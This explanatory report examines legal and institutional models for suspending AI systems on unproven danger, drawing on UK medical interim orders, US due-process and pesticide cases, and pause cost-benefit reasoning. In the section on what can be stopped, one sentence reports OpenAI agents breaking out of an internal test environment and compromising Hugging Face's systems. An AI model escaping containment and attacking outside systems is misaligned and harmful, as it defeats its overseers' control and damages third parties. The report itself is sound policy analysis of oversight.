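# Suspending AI systems on suspected but unproven danger: legal and institutional models

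## What it means to suspend something before fault is proven

A suspension is a temporary stop, ordered to prevent harm while someone establishes the facts. Food inspectors, drug regulators, aviation authorities and medical tribunals all have some version of this power, and governments have recently begun to apply it to artificial intelligence. A suspension differs from a finding of fault, which is a formal decision, made after hearing the evidence, that someone broke a rule or caused harm. Two British medical cases show the difference.

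Dr Dean Patterson came to fear that Covid-19 vaccines were damaging patients' hearts, and he posted about it prolifically on social media, even after requests to stop. A tribunal suspended him for 12 months while the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, investigates his fitness to practise. The tribunal did not decide whether he was unfit to practise, and that question is still open. In July 2026 the High Court dismissed his challenge to the suspension, according to 11KBW (2026), a barristers' chambers with a member who acted for the regulator.

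An interim order is a suspension or a set of conditions that binds a professional while an investigation runs. Interim orders exist because a verdict can take years. In August 2020, Dr Yasser Adly Abdel Rahman joined the wrong part of a young man's small intestine to his stomach, and the patient lived only because another surgeon operated again. By July 2021, the tribunal service had placed conditions on Abdel Rahman's registration. More than five years after the operation, a tribunal considered expert evidence, found the case proved and struck Abdel Rahman off the medical register, according to IBTimes UK's *NHS Surgeon Who Connected the Wrong Organs During Emergency Operation*.

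Under the General Medical Council's June 2025 guidance, *Decisions on interim orders (Doctors)*, a tribunal considering an interim order makes no findings of fact, but it does weigh how cogent the information is, and the concern must be credible. A referral based only on hearsay or speculation may be premature, though a lack of corroboration early in an investigation is not a bar.

### Suspension, sanction, recall, ban and moratorium

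A sanction responds to proven fault, whereas an interim suspension comes before proof. The distinction has practical consequences in English law, even though a suspended doctor is kept from work either way. In *The Interaction Between Punitive and Protective Suspension Orders for UK Doctors*, Gallagher, Kaczmarek and Reissner (2026) describe a Court of Appeal ruling that time spent under an interim suspension should count towards a later suspension if the later one marks the gravity of the misconduct, but has little or no relevance if it protects the public. The reasoning is sound because a person can serve a punishment in advance, but a past suspension does not keep patients safe in the future.

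A suspension stops further sale or use of a product, while a recall tries to retrieve goods that have already left the factory. Regulators often order both together. A permanent ban, unlike a suspension, gives the product no way to return to sale or use. A suspension with no end date, or with return conditions that nobody could meet, is effectively a permanent ban.

An industry-wide moratorium, unlike the suspension of one system, stops every member of a class, including those nobody has any evidence against. In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In the same essay, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he called a general stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".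 These positions are consistent, and the case for suspending one system does not depend on the case for a moratorium.

Authorities suspend on three grounds, which need different evidence. The most familiar is suspected danger, where there is reason to think that a product or person will hurt someone. The second is incapacity, where a person or organisation cannot currently do the work safely, such as a surgeon with an untreated illness. Incapacity carries no blame. The third is an unproven breach, where someone appears to have broken a rule or condition but the inquiry has not finished. The General Medical Council recognises all three grounds: its staff may seek an interim order where there is a real and immediate risk to patients, where a doctor does not see how a health condition is affecting them, or where the evidence suggests that a doctor has probably breached earlier restrictions.

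The ground for a suspension matters most at the end of the suspension. Someone suspended as a suspected danger returns when the suspicion proves false or the danger has gone. A suspension for incapacity ends when the person recovers, and one for an alleged breach ends with the result of the inquiry. Anthropic's delay is closest to a suspension for incapacity, although no authority ordered it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how far the model's behaviour accords with human intentions.

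### Six questions for any power to suspend

The regimes in the following sections differ in almost everything except that each must settle the same six matters.

1. Who may order the stop? It may be an inspector, a minister, a court, a tribunal or the company itself.
2. On what trigger? The trigger is the fact or suspicion that must exist before anyone may order a suspension. In some US statutes it is an "imminent hazard", which lets a regulator suspend a product before the full procedure ends.
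3. By what standard of proof? This is how strong the evidence for the trigger must be. The precautionary principle in European Union law permits protective measures before scientists have resolved their uncertainty about a risk.
4. For how long? Some orders lapse on a fixed date, while others run until somebody lifts them. A clinical hold, by which the US drug regulator forbids a human trial to start or continue, lasts until the sponsor has met the stated concerns.
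5. With what hearing and review? A prior hearing gives the affected party a chance to answer the case before the suspension takes effect, and a later hearing gives that chance afterwards.
6. On what return conditions? These are the things that the suspended party must show or change before resuming.

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, instead asks what can technically be interrupted, who has authority to interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. His fourth question matters for the fifth one above, since a hearing does little good if the only people able to judge the evidence work for the company under suspicion. But the length of a suspension and the system's return to operation need their own questions. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none with a complete account of when operation may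 resume.

His simplest example is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone who sees a person in trouble may press it, without permission or proof. At a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The first question therefore also includes whether the people who hold the power will use it.

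### When a pause is worth its cost

The basic decision rule is to pause a system when the expected harm prevented is greater than the loss from pausing. If *C* is the loss, *H* is the harm and *p* is the probability of that harm, this means pausing when *p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* ÷ *H*.

In a hypothetical case, a 30-day pause costs $40 million and would avert a harm of $5 billion. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of harm is above 0.8% ($40 million divided by $5 billion). This is far below the ordinary civil standard of proof, which requires a claimant to show that something is more likely than not. An authority that had to prove future harm to that standard would have to refuse nearly every worthwhile pause. That is the main reason suspension regimes require credible evidence of a risk and leave proof of harm or fault for later.

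The rule assumes that the pause will yield information or a fix. If 30 days of work would uncover and cure the danger only one time in four, the expected benefit falls to a quarter and the break-even probability rises to 3.2%. If the pause yields nothing and the same system resumes unchanged on day 31, a feared one-time disaster is only postponed. Even if that disaster were certain, delaying a $5 billion loss by 30 days would be worth about $20 million at a discount rate of 5% a year, which is half the cost of the pause. A product that injures a few people every day is different, because each day off the market spares that day's victims whether or not anyone learns anything. So an authority that suspends a system to prevent a rare catastrophe needs a plan to investigate or repair it during the pause.

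The threshold also depends on how long the pause lasts and how much of the harm the company would bear. At the same daily cost, a pause of 180 days comes to $240 million and breaks even at 4.8%, so a suspension that was justified on the first day may not remain so. A company that expected to bear only $1 billion of the $5 billion harm would pause only above 4%, which leaves a range of risks where the public would want a stop and the company would not. Competition widens that range. In *Deployment Corrections*, a study of how developers might restrict AI models already in use, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list reputational, financial and legal costs among the deterrents, and warn that a company that pulls its model may lose ground to competitors that do not.

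A serious objection to the rule is that anyone who wants a stop can get one by naming a bigger catastrophe, because *H* can be enormous. At $50 billion, the break-even probability drops to 0.08%, and no one can estimate a probability that small with any confidence. The rule can still help to choose between pauses once there is evidence for *p* and *H*, but it cannot supply that evidence. A legal trigger partly addresses this problem by requiring a definite fact before the calculation begins.

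### False alarms and the need for quick review

Any test that catches most dangerous systems will also catch some safe ones, and where danger is rare, it can flag more safe systems than dangerous ones. In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 systems (5%) are dangerous and 950 are safe. A test flags 90% of the dangerous systems, or 45, and 10% of the safe ones, or 95. Of the 140 flagged systems, only 45, or about 32%, are dangerous. If every flagged system is suspended, roughly two in three suspensions fall on a safe system, even though the test classifies 90% of systems correctly.

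Suspending all 140 systems is still clearly right if each dangerous one would cause the $5 billion harm of the earlier example, because a 32% chance of danger is forty times the break-even figure. But suspending the 95 safe systems costs their owners and users $3.8 billion in the first 30 days, and about as much in every further month. The authority therefore has reason to suspend quickly to limit the harm from the 45 dangerous systems, and then to review quickly to limit the losses from suspending the safe ones.

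Reviews of suspensions are sometimes slow. Dr Helen Webberley received a two-month suspension in June 2022, with an immediate order to keep her from practising during any appeal. She won in the High Court nine months later. As Gallagher and colleagues point out, she had in effect served nine months for a two-month sanction that the court overturned. A tribunal had already found against her, so she was not suspended on bare suspicion, but the protective order worked the same way, lasting as long as the review took.

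The review also has to be more accurate than the test that raised the alarm. If the authority repeated the same test on the 140, it would clear about 86 of the safe systems and 4 or 5 of the dangerous ones. The share of dangerous systems among those cleared would be 5%, the same as before any testing, because a failure and a pass on tests of equal quality cancel out. A review that missed only 1% of dangerous systems and cleared 95% of safe ones would release about 90 of the 95 safe systems. About 0.5% of the systems released would be dangerous, which is below the break-even point. Evidence of that quality usually has to come from the suspended party, who knows the system best. A hearing therefore helps separate true alarms from false ones, besides being a matter of fairness.

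### What can be stopped in an AI system

An order suspending an AI system can take effect at several stages, and 2026 produced an example of each. Most of the systems involved are frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time.

The earliest stage is training. Anthropic's delay applied to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Stopping at this stage prevents a dangerous capability from developing, but the decision must be made when there is the least evidence about what the model will do.

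The next stage is use inside the company. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to build later ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Internal use is easy to overlook, but it has already caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An order against public release would not have covered those agents.

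Most people think of suspension as happening at the public access stage. OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model at that stage, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

A developer can also stop a single capability and leave the rest running. O'Brien and colleagues describe several partial stops: blocking particular users, limiting how many outputs a model can produce in an hour, filtering outputs, or prohibiting high-stakes applications. Narrow stops disrupt less, so the break-even rule justifies them at lower probabilities of harm, but developers have to prepare for them. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez recounts.

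All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. A model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, which are set during training, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run it. Some developers publish their weights, which benefits research, private use and competition. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that hosts its own model can monitor use, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, but it can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded. The new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. An authority might still order websites to stop offering the files, which would slow new downloads, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that no method exists for recalling all the copies already made.

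Suspending such models can therefore take full effect only before release. The same report puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a capability that an authority suspends in a hosted model today could be available within a year on private computers, where no order could suspend it.

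## United States courts since 1908: acting first and holding the hearing later

The US Constitution forbids the federal government and the states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without "due process of law". Since 1908, the Supreme Court has let officials act before holding a hearing in a widening range of cases, as long as a hearing follows. The cases deal with how much evidence officials need before acting, how soon the hearing must come, and who bears the loss if the action was a mistake.

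### Suspect poultry and misleading vitamins

In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a dispute over forty-seven barrels of poultry. In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors came to the company's cold storage plant, declared the poultry putrid and demanded it so they could destroy it. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy decayed food, and gave the owner no hearing. When the company refused, the inspectors stopped all goods from entering or leaving the plant. The company sued, claiming that the poultry was wholesome and would stay so for three months.

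The Court held that the city needed no hearing before destroying food that was unfit to eat, because such food endangers whoever buys it. The owner could get a hearing afterwards by suing the inspectors for damages. The inspectors' opinion of the poultry would not bind the owner in that suit, and the inspectors would lose unless a jury found that the food really had been unwholesome.

The company's best argument was that frozen poultry posed no emergency, because the city had three months to hold a hearing. The Court answered that someone would have to guard the barrels in the meantime, at some expense and perhaps without success, and that the legislature could decide whether a prior hearing was worth the trouble. It did not answer the company's other point, that destroying the poultry would also destroy the owner's evidence. This loss of evidence is a good reason to prefer suspension to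 destruction wherever both would protect the public. The Court did say that closing the whole plant seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but the company's lawyer had set that complaint aside to get a ruling on the constitutional question.

Forty-two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a harmless product with a misleading label. *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950) concerned Nutrilite, a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and synthetic vitamins. The 1947 version of a booklet used by its salesmen claimed that Nutrilite had cured or greatly helped dozens of complaints, including asthma, deafness and lack of ambition. The company toned the booklet down several times, but regulators still considered it misleading. Between September and December 1948, the government made eleven seizures and filed a lawsuit for each.

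Federal law normally allowed only one such suit at a time over the same alleged mislabelling, but Congress had lifted that limit where the regulator had probable cause (reasonable grounds) to believe that a product was dangerous or its label fraudulent or materially misleading. The regulator could reach that belief without hearing from the company. The Court upheld this because the regulator's belief had no effect by itself. The Attorney General still had to decide whether to sue, and the company would then get a full hearing in court. The Court said that one hearing at some stage is enough where only property is at stake.

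Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought the majority had ignored the real dispute. The trial court had found that the government filed suits in widely separated places to harass the company, and intended the publicity to damage its business before any case came to trial. Nutrilite had been on sale for years with the regulator's knowledge. The majority did not reject these findings, but held that the trial court had no power to review the regulator's decision that it had probable cause, and that the company's relief was to have the suits merged into one. *Ewing* therefore leaves a business with little protection, until trial, against a regulator that acts in bad faith.

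### The three factors of *Mathews v. Eldridge*

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court moved in the other direction. It required a hearing much like a trial before a state could cut off welfare payments, because a family that wrongly lost them might have nothing to live on while it waited for a later hearing. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) halted this expansion of hearing rights and set the test that American courts still use.

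George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency read reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, concluded that he was no longer disabled, and invited him to respond in writing. He disagreed, and the government stopped his payments without an oral hearing. To decide whether he should have had one first, the Court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest that the official action affects.
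2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and the probable value of any further safeguard.
3. The government's interest, including the expense and administrative work that more procedure would bring.

A claimant who eventually won would receive every missed payment, so the private interest at stake was Eldridge's income while he waited. That wait could exceed a year, and the Court accepted that the hardship might be significant. But disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, and a claimant who became destitute could apply for other help.

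On the risk of error, the agency's decisions depended mostly on written reports by doctors, which an oral hearing would do little to improve. Trade unions supporting Eldridge said that 58.6% of the agency's reconsidered decisions were reversed when claimants appealed further. The government put the rate at 3.3%, measuring reversals against all denials of benefits and excluding reversals the agency made on its own reconsideration. Both figures can be accurate, because the unions counted only people who persisted as far as a hearing, while the government counted every unchallenged decision as correct, including decisions against people who were too ill or discouraged to appeal. The Court gave neither figure much weight.

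In weighing the public interest, the Court expected nearly everyone to demand a hearing if payments continued until the hearing. The hearings and extra payments would cost money that might otherwise go to people who deserved it. The Court ruled against Eldridge. Justice William Brennan dissented, noting that after the payments stopped, the family lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

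The test lists the factors judges must weigh but not how much weight each should get, so judges who agree on the facts can still disagree about the result. It works best for identifying which fact matters most in a given dispute, which in Eldridge's case was the reliability of medical reports.

### Suspended at once, but owed a prompt hearing

*Barry v. Barchi* (1979) is the most useful case for interim suspensions because the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the state about how much evidence it needed but ruled against it on the timing of the hearing. John Barchi trained harness racehorses in New York. In June 1976 his horse Be Alert finished second at Monticello Raceway, and a urine test then found a drug. Barchi said he knew nothing about it, and two lie-detector tests supported his claim. State officials suspended his licence for 15 days anyway. The Court held that they could do so without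 a prior hearing, as long as they had probable cause to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that Barchi had been at least negligent.

The majority's reasoning fits the three *Mathews* factors, although it did not recite them. Barchi's private interest was substantial because his livelihood depended on the licence. The risk of error was tolerable because an expert had tested the horse, New York's rules presumed that the trainer of a drugged horse had been negligent unless the trainer could show otherwise, and Barchi had been able to give investigators his side of the story. The public interest was in keeping races honest and protecting the people who bet on them.

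The balance changed once the suspension took effect. New York law let Barchi demand a hearing, but it set no deadline for holding one and gave the state up to 30 days afterwards to decide, with the suspension in force throughout. He would probably have served all 15 days before anyone tested the case against him. The Court saw little or no public benefit in that delay, because Barchi was already suspended. It ruled that the suspension violated due process because he had no assurance of a prompt hearing and decision.

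An invented example shows why the timing of hearings matters. Suppose officials suspect ten trainers, eight guilty and two innocent. A suspension costs a trainer $1,000 a day, a guilty trainer who keeps racing costs other people $2,000 a day, and a hearing takes ten days. If the hearings come first, the eight guilty trainers race for ten more days and cost the public $160,000. If officials suspend all ten first, the two innocent trainers lose only $20,000, so suspending first is much better. But if the hearings then take 100 days, the innocent trainers lose $200,000, which is more than the $160,000 the public would have lost if prompt hearings had come first. The extra 90 days protect nobody, because the guilty trainers would have stayed suspended after a prompt hearing anyway.

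A short suspension can also be as final for a trainer as a revocation. Four of the nine justices, in an opinion by Brennan, pointed out that owners move their horses to another trainer as soon as a suspension begins, and often never bring them back. These justices wanted a full hearing either before the suspension or immediately after it. They also doubted that the state needed to act urgently, since 16 days had passed between the drug test and the suspension. The majority had counted the same 16 days in the state's favour, as time in which Barchi could tell his side. Both points are fair, but a regulator that waits two weeks and then claims to have no time for even a short hearing gives people reason to suspect that it did not want one.

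### Drivers, mines, a banker and a police officer

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on driving licences in *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) on the same day it decided Barchi's case. Police in Acton, Massachusetts, arrested Donald Montrym for drunk driving after a collision and asked him to take a breath test. He refused. About twenty minutes later, after speaking to a lawyer, he asked to take the test, but the police declined. State law imposed a 90-day suspension for refusing, whether or not the driver was drunk. A court dismissed the drunk-driving charge, but the state suspended his licence five days later.

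Montrym lost five to four. The suspension could last at most 90 days, whereas an Illinois law the Court had upheld two years earlier allowed a year or more. Massachusetts drivers could also get a hearing at a local office immediately after surrendering their licence. The risk of error was limited because the police officer reported under penalty of perjury on events he had seen himself, and a second officer had to witness the refusal. The majority required only a "reasonably reliable basis" for the facts that justified the suspension, provided that prompt review would follow. A prior hearing would also have defeated the law's purpose, because drivers would have refused the test and then demanded hearings to delay losing their licences.

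The majority's reasoning is less convincing where it counts deterring drunk driving, and pressing drivers to take the test, among the reasons for acting quickly. Those aims depend on drivers disliking the suspension, much as they would dislike a fine. The majority's remaining reason, getting a possibly dangerous driver off the road, is a stronger justification for skipping a prior hearing.

More was at stake in mine closures, because one order could stop an entire business. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 let federal inspectors halt a strip mine at once if a violation put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Lower courts disagreed about whether this power was constitutional. A federal court in Virginia thought that stopping a mine for 30 days without notice or a hearing denied due process, according to the Environmental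 Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*. A court in Tennessee found no due process violation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus* (1980).

In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the closure orders as a response to situations that called for swift action. The statute confined inspectors to fairly specific dangers and let a mine operator apply for temporary relief and receive an answer within five days. The Court ruled only on the mining companies' challenge to the law as written, so an operator could still argue later that an inspector had misused the power against a particular mine.

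By the late 1980s the Court was considering who had found grounds for the suspicion. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), a grand jury had indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks. The FDIC suspended him without a prior hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days after the hearing. The Court unanimously accepted this maximum of 90 days. It reasoned that a rushed regulator might keep the officer suspended out of caution, so some delay could help him as well as the public.

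A lawyer later summarized *Mallen* in oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court as holding that an important public interest can sometimes justify postponing the hearing if there is also substantial assurance that the suspension has a basis. In that case, the indictment gave that assurance because it came from a grand jury and not from the FDIC.

*Gilbert v. Homar* (1997) concerned Richard Homar, a campus police officer at East Stroudsburg University in Pennsylvania. Police arrested him during a drug raid and charged him with a felony, and the university immediately suspended him without pay. The Supreme Court held unanimously that he was not entitled to a hearing before the suspension, because an independent body had arrested and charged him and because the public needs to trust its police. The charges were dropped within a week. A suspension based on someone else's accusation needs new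 support once that accusation is withdrawn, but the university kept Homar suspended for more than two weeks before hearing his side. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether that was soon enough.

### The licence rule in the Administrative Procedure Act

The Constitution sets only a minimum, and Congress has added a rule for federal licences. Under section 558(c) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must normally give a licence holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify suspension or revocation, and a chance to show or achieve compliance, before it opens proceedings. The agency may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". The Act's definition of a licence includes permits, certificates, approvals and registrations.

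The safety exception in section 558(c) removes the agency's duty to give a warning and a second chance, but the agency still needs another statute that lets it suspend the licence. The section also does not help against a product that anyone may sell without permission, since there is no licence to suspend.

New York's equivalent requires more of officials. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Barchi's case, a New York agency that wants to suspend a licence immediately must find that public health, safety or welfare "imperatively requires emergency action" and state that finding in the order. It must then start and finish the full proceedings promptly. The law took effect too late for Barchi, but in 1977 a state appeals court used it to annul the same racing board's suspension of a racetrack vet because the board had made no such finding. Making a written finding takes an agency very little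 effort, and it gives a reviewing court something definite to test.

### Detention as regulation, and why liberty gets more protection

Jailing a person is more severe than suspending a licence. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could jail people before trial because they might be dangerous. Prosecutors alleged that Anthony Salerno was the boss of the Genovese crime family and that Vincent Cafaro was one of its captains. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allowed a judge to hold them if no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people.

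The two men argued that this was punishment without a conviction. The Court disagreed by six votes to three and classed the detention as regulation. It found that Congress had meant to prevent danger, not to punish, and that detention served that purpose without being excessive. The Act covered only serious crimes, gave the defendant a prompt hearing, and kept detainees apart from convicts as far as practicable. The law on speedy trials also limited how long detention could last.

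By the same reasoning, officials cannot turn a punitive suspension into a preventive one by renaming it, because its terms have to fit a protective purpose. A suspension that outlasts the danger, or is far wider than the danger requires, starts to look like a penalty. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the distinction was too easy to manipulate, since a legislature could call almost any penalty "regulation". The second part of the Court's test answers this serious worry only if judges look at how a measure operates.

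The Bail Reform Act also required far more proof than any of the licence cases. The government had to prove its case by "clear and convincing evidence", a standard well above probable cause, at a hearing before a judge. The defendant could have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and question the government's witnesses. The judge had to give written reasons, and the defendant could appeal at once. Freedom from confinement is a more basic interest than a licence, and time spent in a cell cannot be recovered. Licence holders can also suffer permanent losses, such as Barchi's clients, but they keep their freedom and can usually earn money in other ways. So a regulator that wants to stop a business should not have to meet the *Salerno* standard merely because the business objects to preventive action.

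### When the later hearing comes too late

The main criticism of acting first is that the business may fail before the hearing. In *Ewing*, the U.S. Supreme Court conceded that repeated seizures could do irreparable damage, but replied that an indictment can also ruin someone without a prior hearing. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a grand jury is at least formally separate from the prosecutor, whereas the regulator in *Ewing* had formed its own suspicion and recommended the seizures itself. The Court had a better answer in *Mallen* and *Gilbert*, because an outsider had already examined the accusation.

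The Court also relies on prompt review to limit the harm of acting before a hearing. This works well when losses build up gradually, but a decision on day 90 is too late for a company that can survive only 45 days without revenue. In *Mallen* the suspended party was a bank officer, who would lose his salary and standing for three months. A small business with rent and wages to pay could close in that time. The Court has never set a single deadline, and it would be hard to choose one that suited bank officers, mines and racehorse trainers.

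Requiring a full hearing first would protect such a business, but the public would carry the risk while the hearing went on. Other measures can reduce the damage with less risk to the public. An official can put the evidence to the company and take its reply before issuing the order, even if there are only a few hours to do it. An order can stop only the suspect activity, which Chicago's inspectors failed to do when they shut a whole plant over forty-seven barrels. A court can also step in early. Montrym recovered his licence after 32 days because a federal judge gave him a temporary order, although the U.S. Supreme Court eventually ruled against him. Even with these measures, some sound businesses will fail because of mistaken stops.

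### Who bears the loss from a mistaken stop

In 1908, officials were supposed to bear the loss if they destroyed property that turned out to be harmless. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on an earlier Massachusetts case, *Miller v. Horton*, in which health officials had ordered the killing of a horse they believed had glanders, a contagious disease. The Massachusetts court accepted that officials might have to kill a suspect animal before any hearing, but said this did not mean the owner of a healthy horse had to bear the loss. A statute could provide for compensation. If it did not, those who killed the horse were liable if it had been healthy.

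The 1908 Court justified destroying food without a hearing partly because the owner could sue afterwards, but that remedy has since shrunk. Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, officials generally do not pay damages for violating constitutional rights unless those rights were clearly established at the time. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many suits against the United States but excludes claims based on officials' discretionary decisions, and a decision to suspend will often be one. There are good reasons for these protections, since an inspector who could be personally liable for an honest mistake would hesitate to act in an emergency. But they also mean that a company that wins its hearing and resumes business may recover nothing for the weeks it was suspended.

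The Constitution also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, but this seldom helps the owner of a suspended business. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a planning agency had stopped most building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the lake. Landowners argued that even a temporary ban on all use of their land should automatically entitle them to payment. The Court rejected that rule six to three.

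Courts must decide case by case, considering the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character and duration of the government's action. The majority feared that automatic payment would push planners into rushed decisions or make them abandon temporary halts. It also warned that a halt of more than a year deserves special scepticism.

*Tahoe-Sierra* is a weaker precedent for businesses than for land. The majority reasoned that land regains its value once a ban ends, but a trainer's clients may not come back, and a product may have lost its market to a competitor. An owner can raise these lasting losses when a court weighs the economic effect, but the outcome is uncertain and the litigation may take years. In practice, reliable protection from mistaken stops has to come from the legislature.

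Whether a legislature should pay companies whose systems are suspended depends partly on whose budget the money comes from. If it came from the regulator's own funds, officials would hesitate most in uncertain cases, which suspension powers exist to handle. Paying from a general public fund would avoid much of that problem. Payment could also be limited to companies that disclosed what they knew and cooperated with the inquiry, so that no company profited from hiding evidence that would have ended the suspension sooner.

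## Pesticides, medicines and food since the 1970s: how much evidence a suspension needs

The Supreme Court has ruled on when officials may act before a hearing, but it has mostly left legislatures to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be. The laws on pesticides, medicines and food have set different thresholds, and the lowest let a regulator stop a product because nobody knows enough about it.

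### Two ways to suspend a pesticide

Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it, which amounts to licensing it for particular uses. To end a registration permanently, the EPA has to cancel it, and a maker that objects can demand a formal hearing. The agency assumes that this hearing would take at least 18 months, according to an order in the Federal Register (2024). Section 6(c) of the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act lets the EPA suspend the product in the meantime if continued use would be an "imminent hazard".

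In an ordinary suspension, the EPA must first notify the maker and set out its findings on the hazard. Under the U.S. Code, the maker then has five days to request an expedited hearing. If it does, it can keep selling the product until the hearing is over, which the EPA expects to take about four months. If it does not, the suspension takes effect and courts cannot review it. According to a Justice Department filing, only the maker can hold off a suspension this way, not the farmers who depend on the product.

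An emergency suspension takes effect immediately and without notice. The EPA must find that there is an imminent hazard and that there is no time to hold a hearing first. The maker can request an expedited hearing afterwards, but the product stays off the market during the hearing. The maker can also challenge the order directly in federal district court, which will overturn it only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or procedurally improper. The order expires after 90 days unless the EPA has given notice by then that it intends to cancel the registration.

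For both kinds of suspension, the EPA considers whether a product's risks would probably outweigh its benefits over a set period. For an ordinary suspension, that period is the 18 months or more that cancellation proceedings take. For an emergency suspension, it is the four months that a suspension hearing takes. A product that injures two people a month would injure at least 36 in the first period and eight in the second.

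This makes sense, because the public is exposed for as long as the procedure lasts. It also means that an agency with slower hearings can more easily justify acting without one. A legislature that wants emergency powers to stay exceptional should therefore fund fast hearings.

### How the courts read "imminent hazard"

Three rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, gave the phrase most of its meaning. The first was *Environmental Defense Fund Inc v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972). The Environmental Defense Fund, a non-profit group, had asked the EPA in December 1970 to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two closely related insecticides. The EPA began cancellation proceedings but refused to suspend. It said farmers now put most of the chemicals into the soil, where they spread little, and that use was declining.

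The court warned the EPA not to limit "imminent hazard" to crises. A substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two that cancellation proceedings would take was enough. Since a suspension involves only a "preliminary assessment of evidence, and probabilities", the EPA did not have to settle a dispute among scientists before deciding. It needed support from respectable scientific authority, even if other respectable authorities disagreed.

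In this case the rule helped the EPA defend a refusal to suspend, but it would also have protected a decision to suspend. When scientists are divided, then, the agency in effect decides. The court still required a proper explanation, and it sent the case back because the EPA had not given one. The EPA had promised to weigh benefits against harms but discussed only harms, and it had not considered restricting the chemicals to certain uses or quantities.

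The EPA refused again in December 1972, but changed its mind in August 1974, a year into the cancellation hearings. After a suspension hearing of about four weeks, it suspended most uses of both chemicals. Shell, the only US manufacturer, challenged the order and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc., and National Audubonsociety, Petitioners, v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975).

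The evidence of danger came from animals. The chemicals caused cancer in five strains of mice, and the EPA saw a "strong probability" that they did so in rats. Shell argued that no one could predict human cancer from mice. The court accepted that the prediction was imprecise but thought it good enough to show a substantial likelihood of harm. Researchers also could not get better evidence by studying people, because they could not find an unexposed group for comparison. In government surveys from 1970 to 1972, more than 96% of human fat samples contained dieldrin. If the law had required proof in humans, the most widespread contaminants would have been the hardest to suspend.

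The outcome of the dispute over heptachlor and chlordane, two more insecticides, depended on the standard of proof. The administrative law judge recommended against suspension because he was "hesitantly unwilling at this time" to find that the chemicals conclusively caused cancer in laboratory animals. The head of the EPA adopted the judge's findings of fact but suspended most uses anyway, because he thought the law required only a probable danger, not the conclusive proof the judge had demanded. The D.C. Circuit upheld him in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). It required "substantial" evidence, which can be less than the weight of the evidence.

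In the 1976 ruling, the court also explained how the two sides share the burden of proof. The EPA must first present evidence that the pesticide is hazardous, and the maker must then persuade the agency that the product is safe enough to stay on sale. Velsicol, the sole manufacturer of the two chemicals, objected that US administrative law normally places the burden on whoever proposes an order. The court replied that this rule only required the EPA to produce evidence first. If the agency had to prove an imminent hazard by the weight of the evidence, the court said, interim protection would be effectively unavailable.

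The court faulted the EPA for letting people use up existing stocks of heptachlor and chlordane without finding out how much was left or whether anyone could retrieve it. A suspension that stops production but lets people use existing stocks may not reduce anyone's exposure for months.

### Dacthal: nine years of waiting for a study

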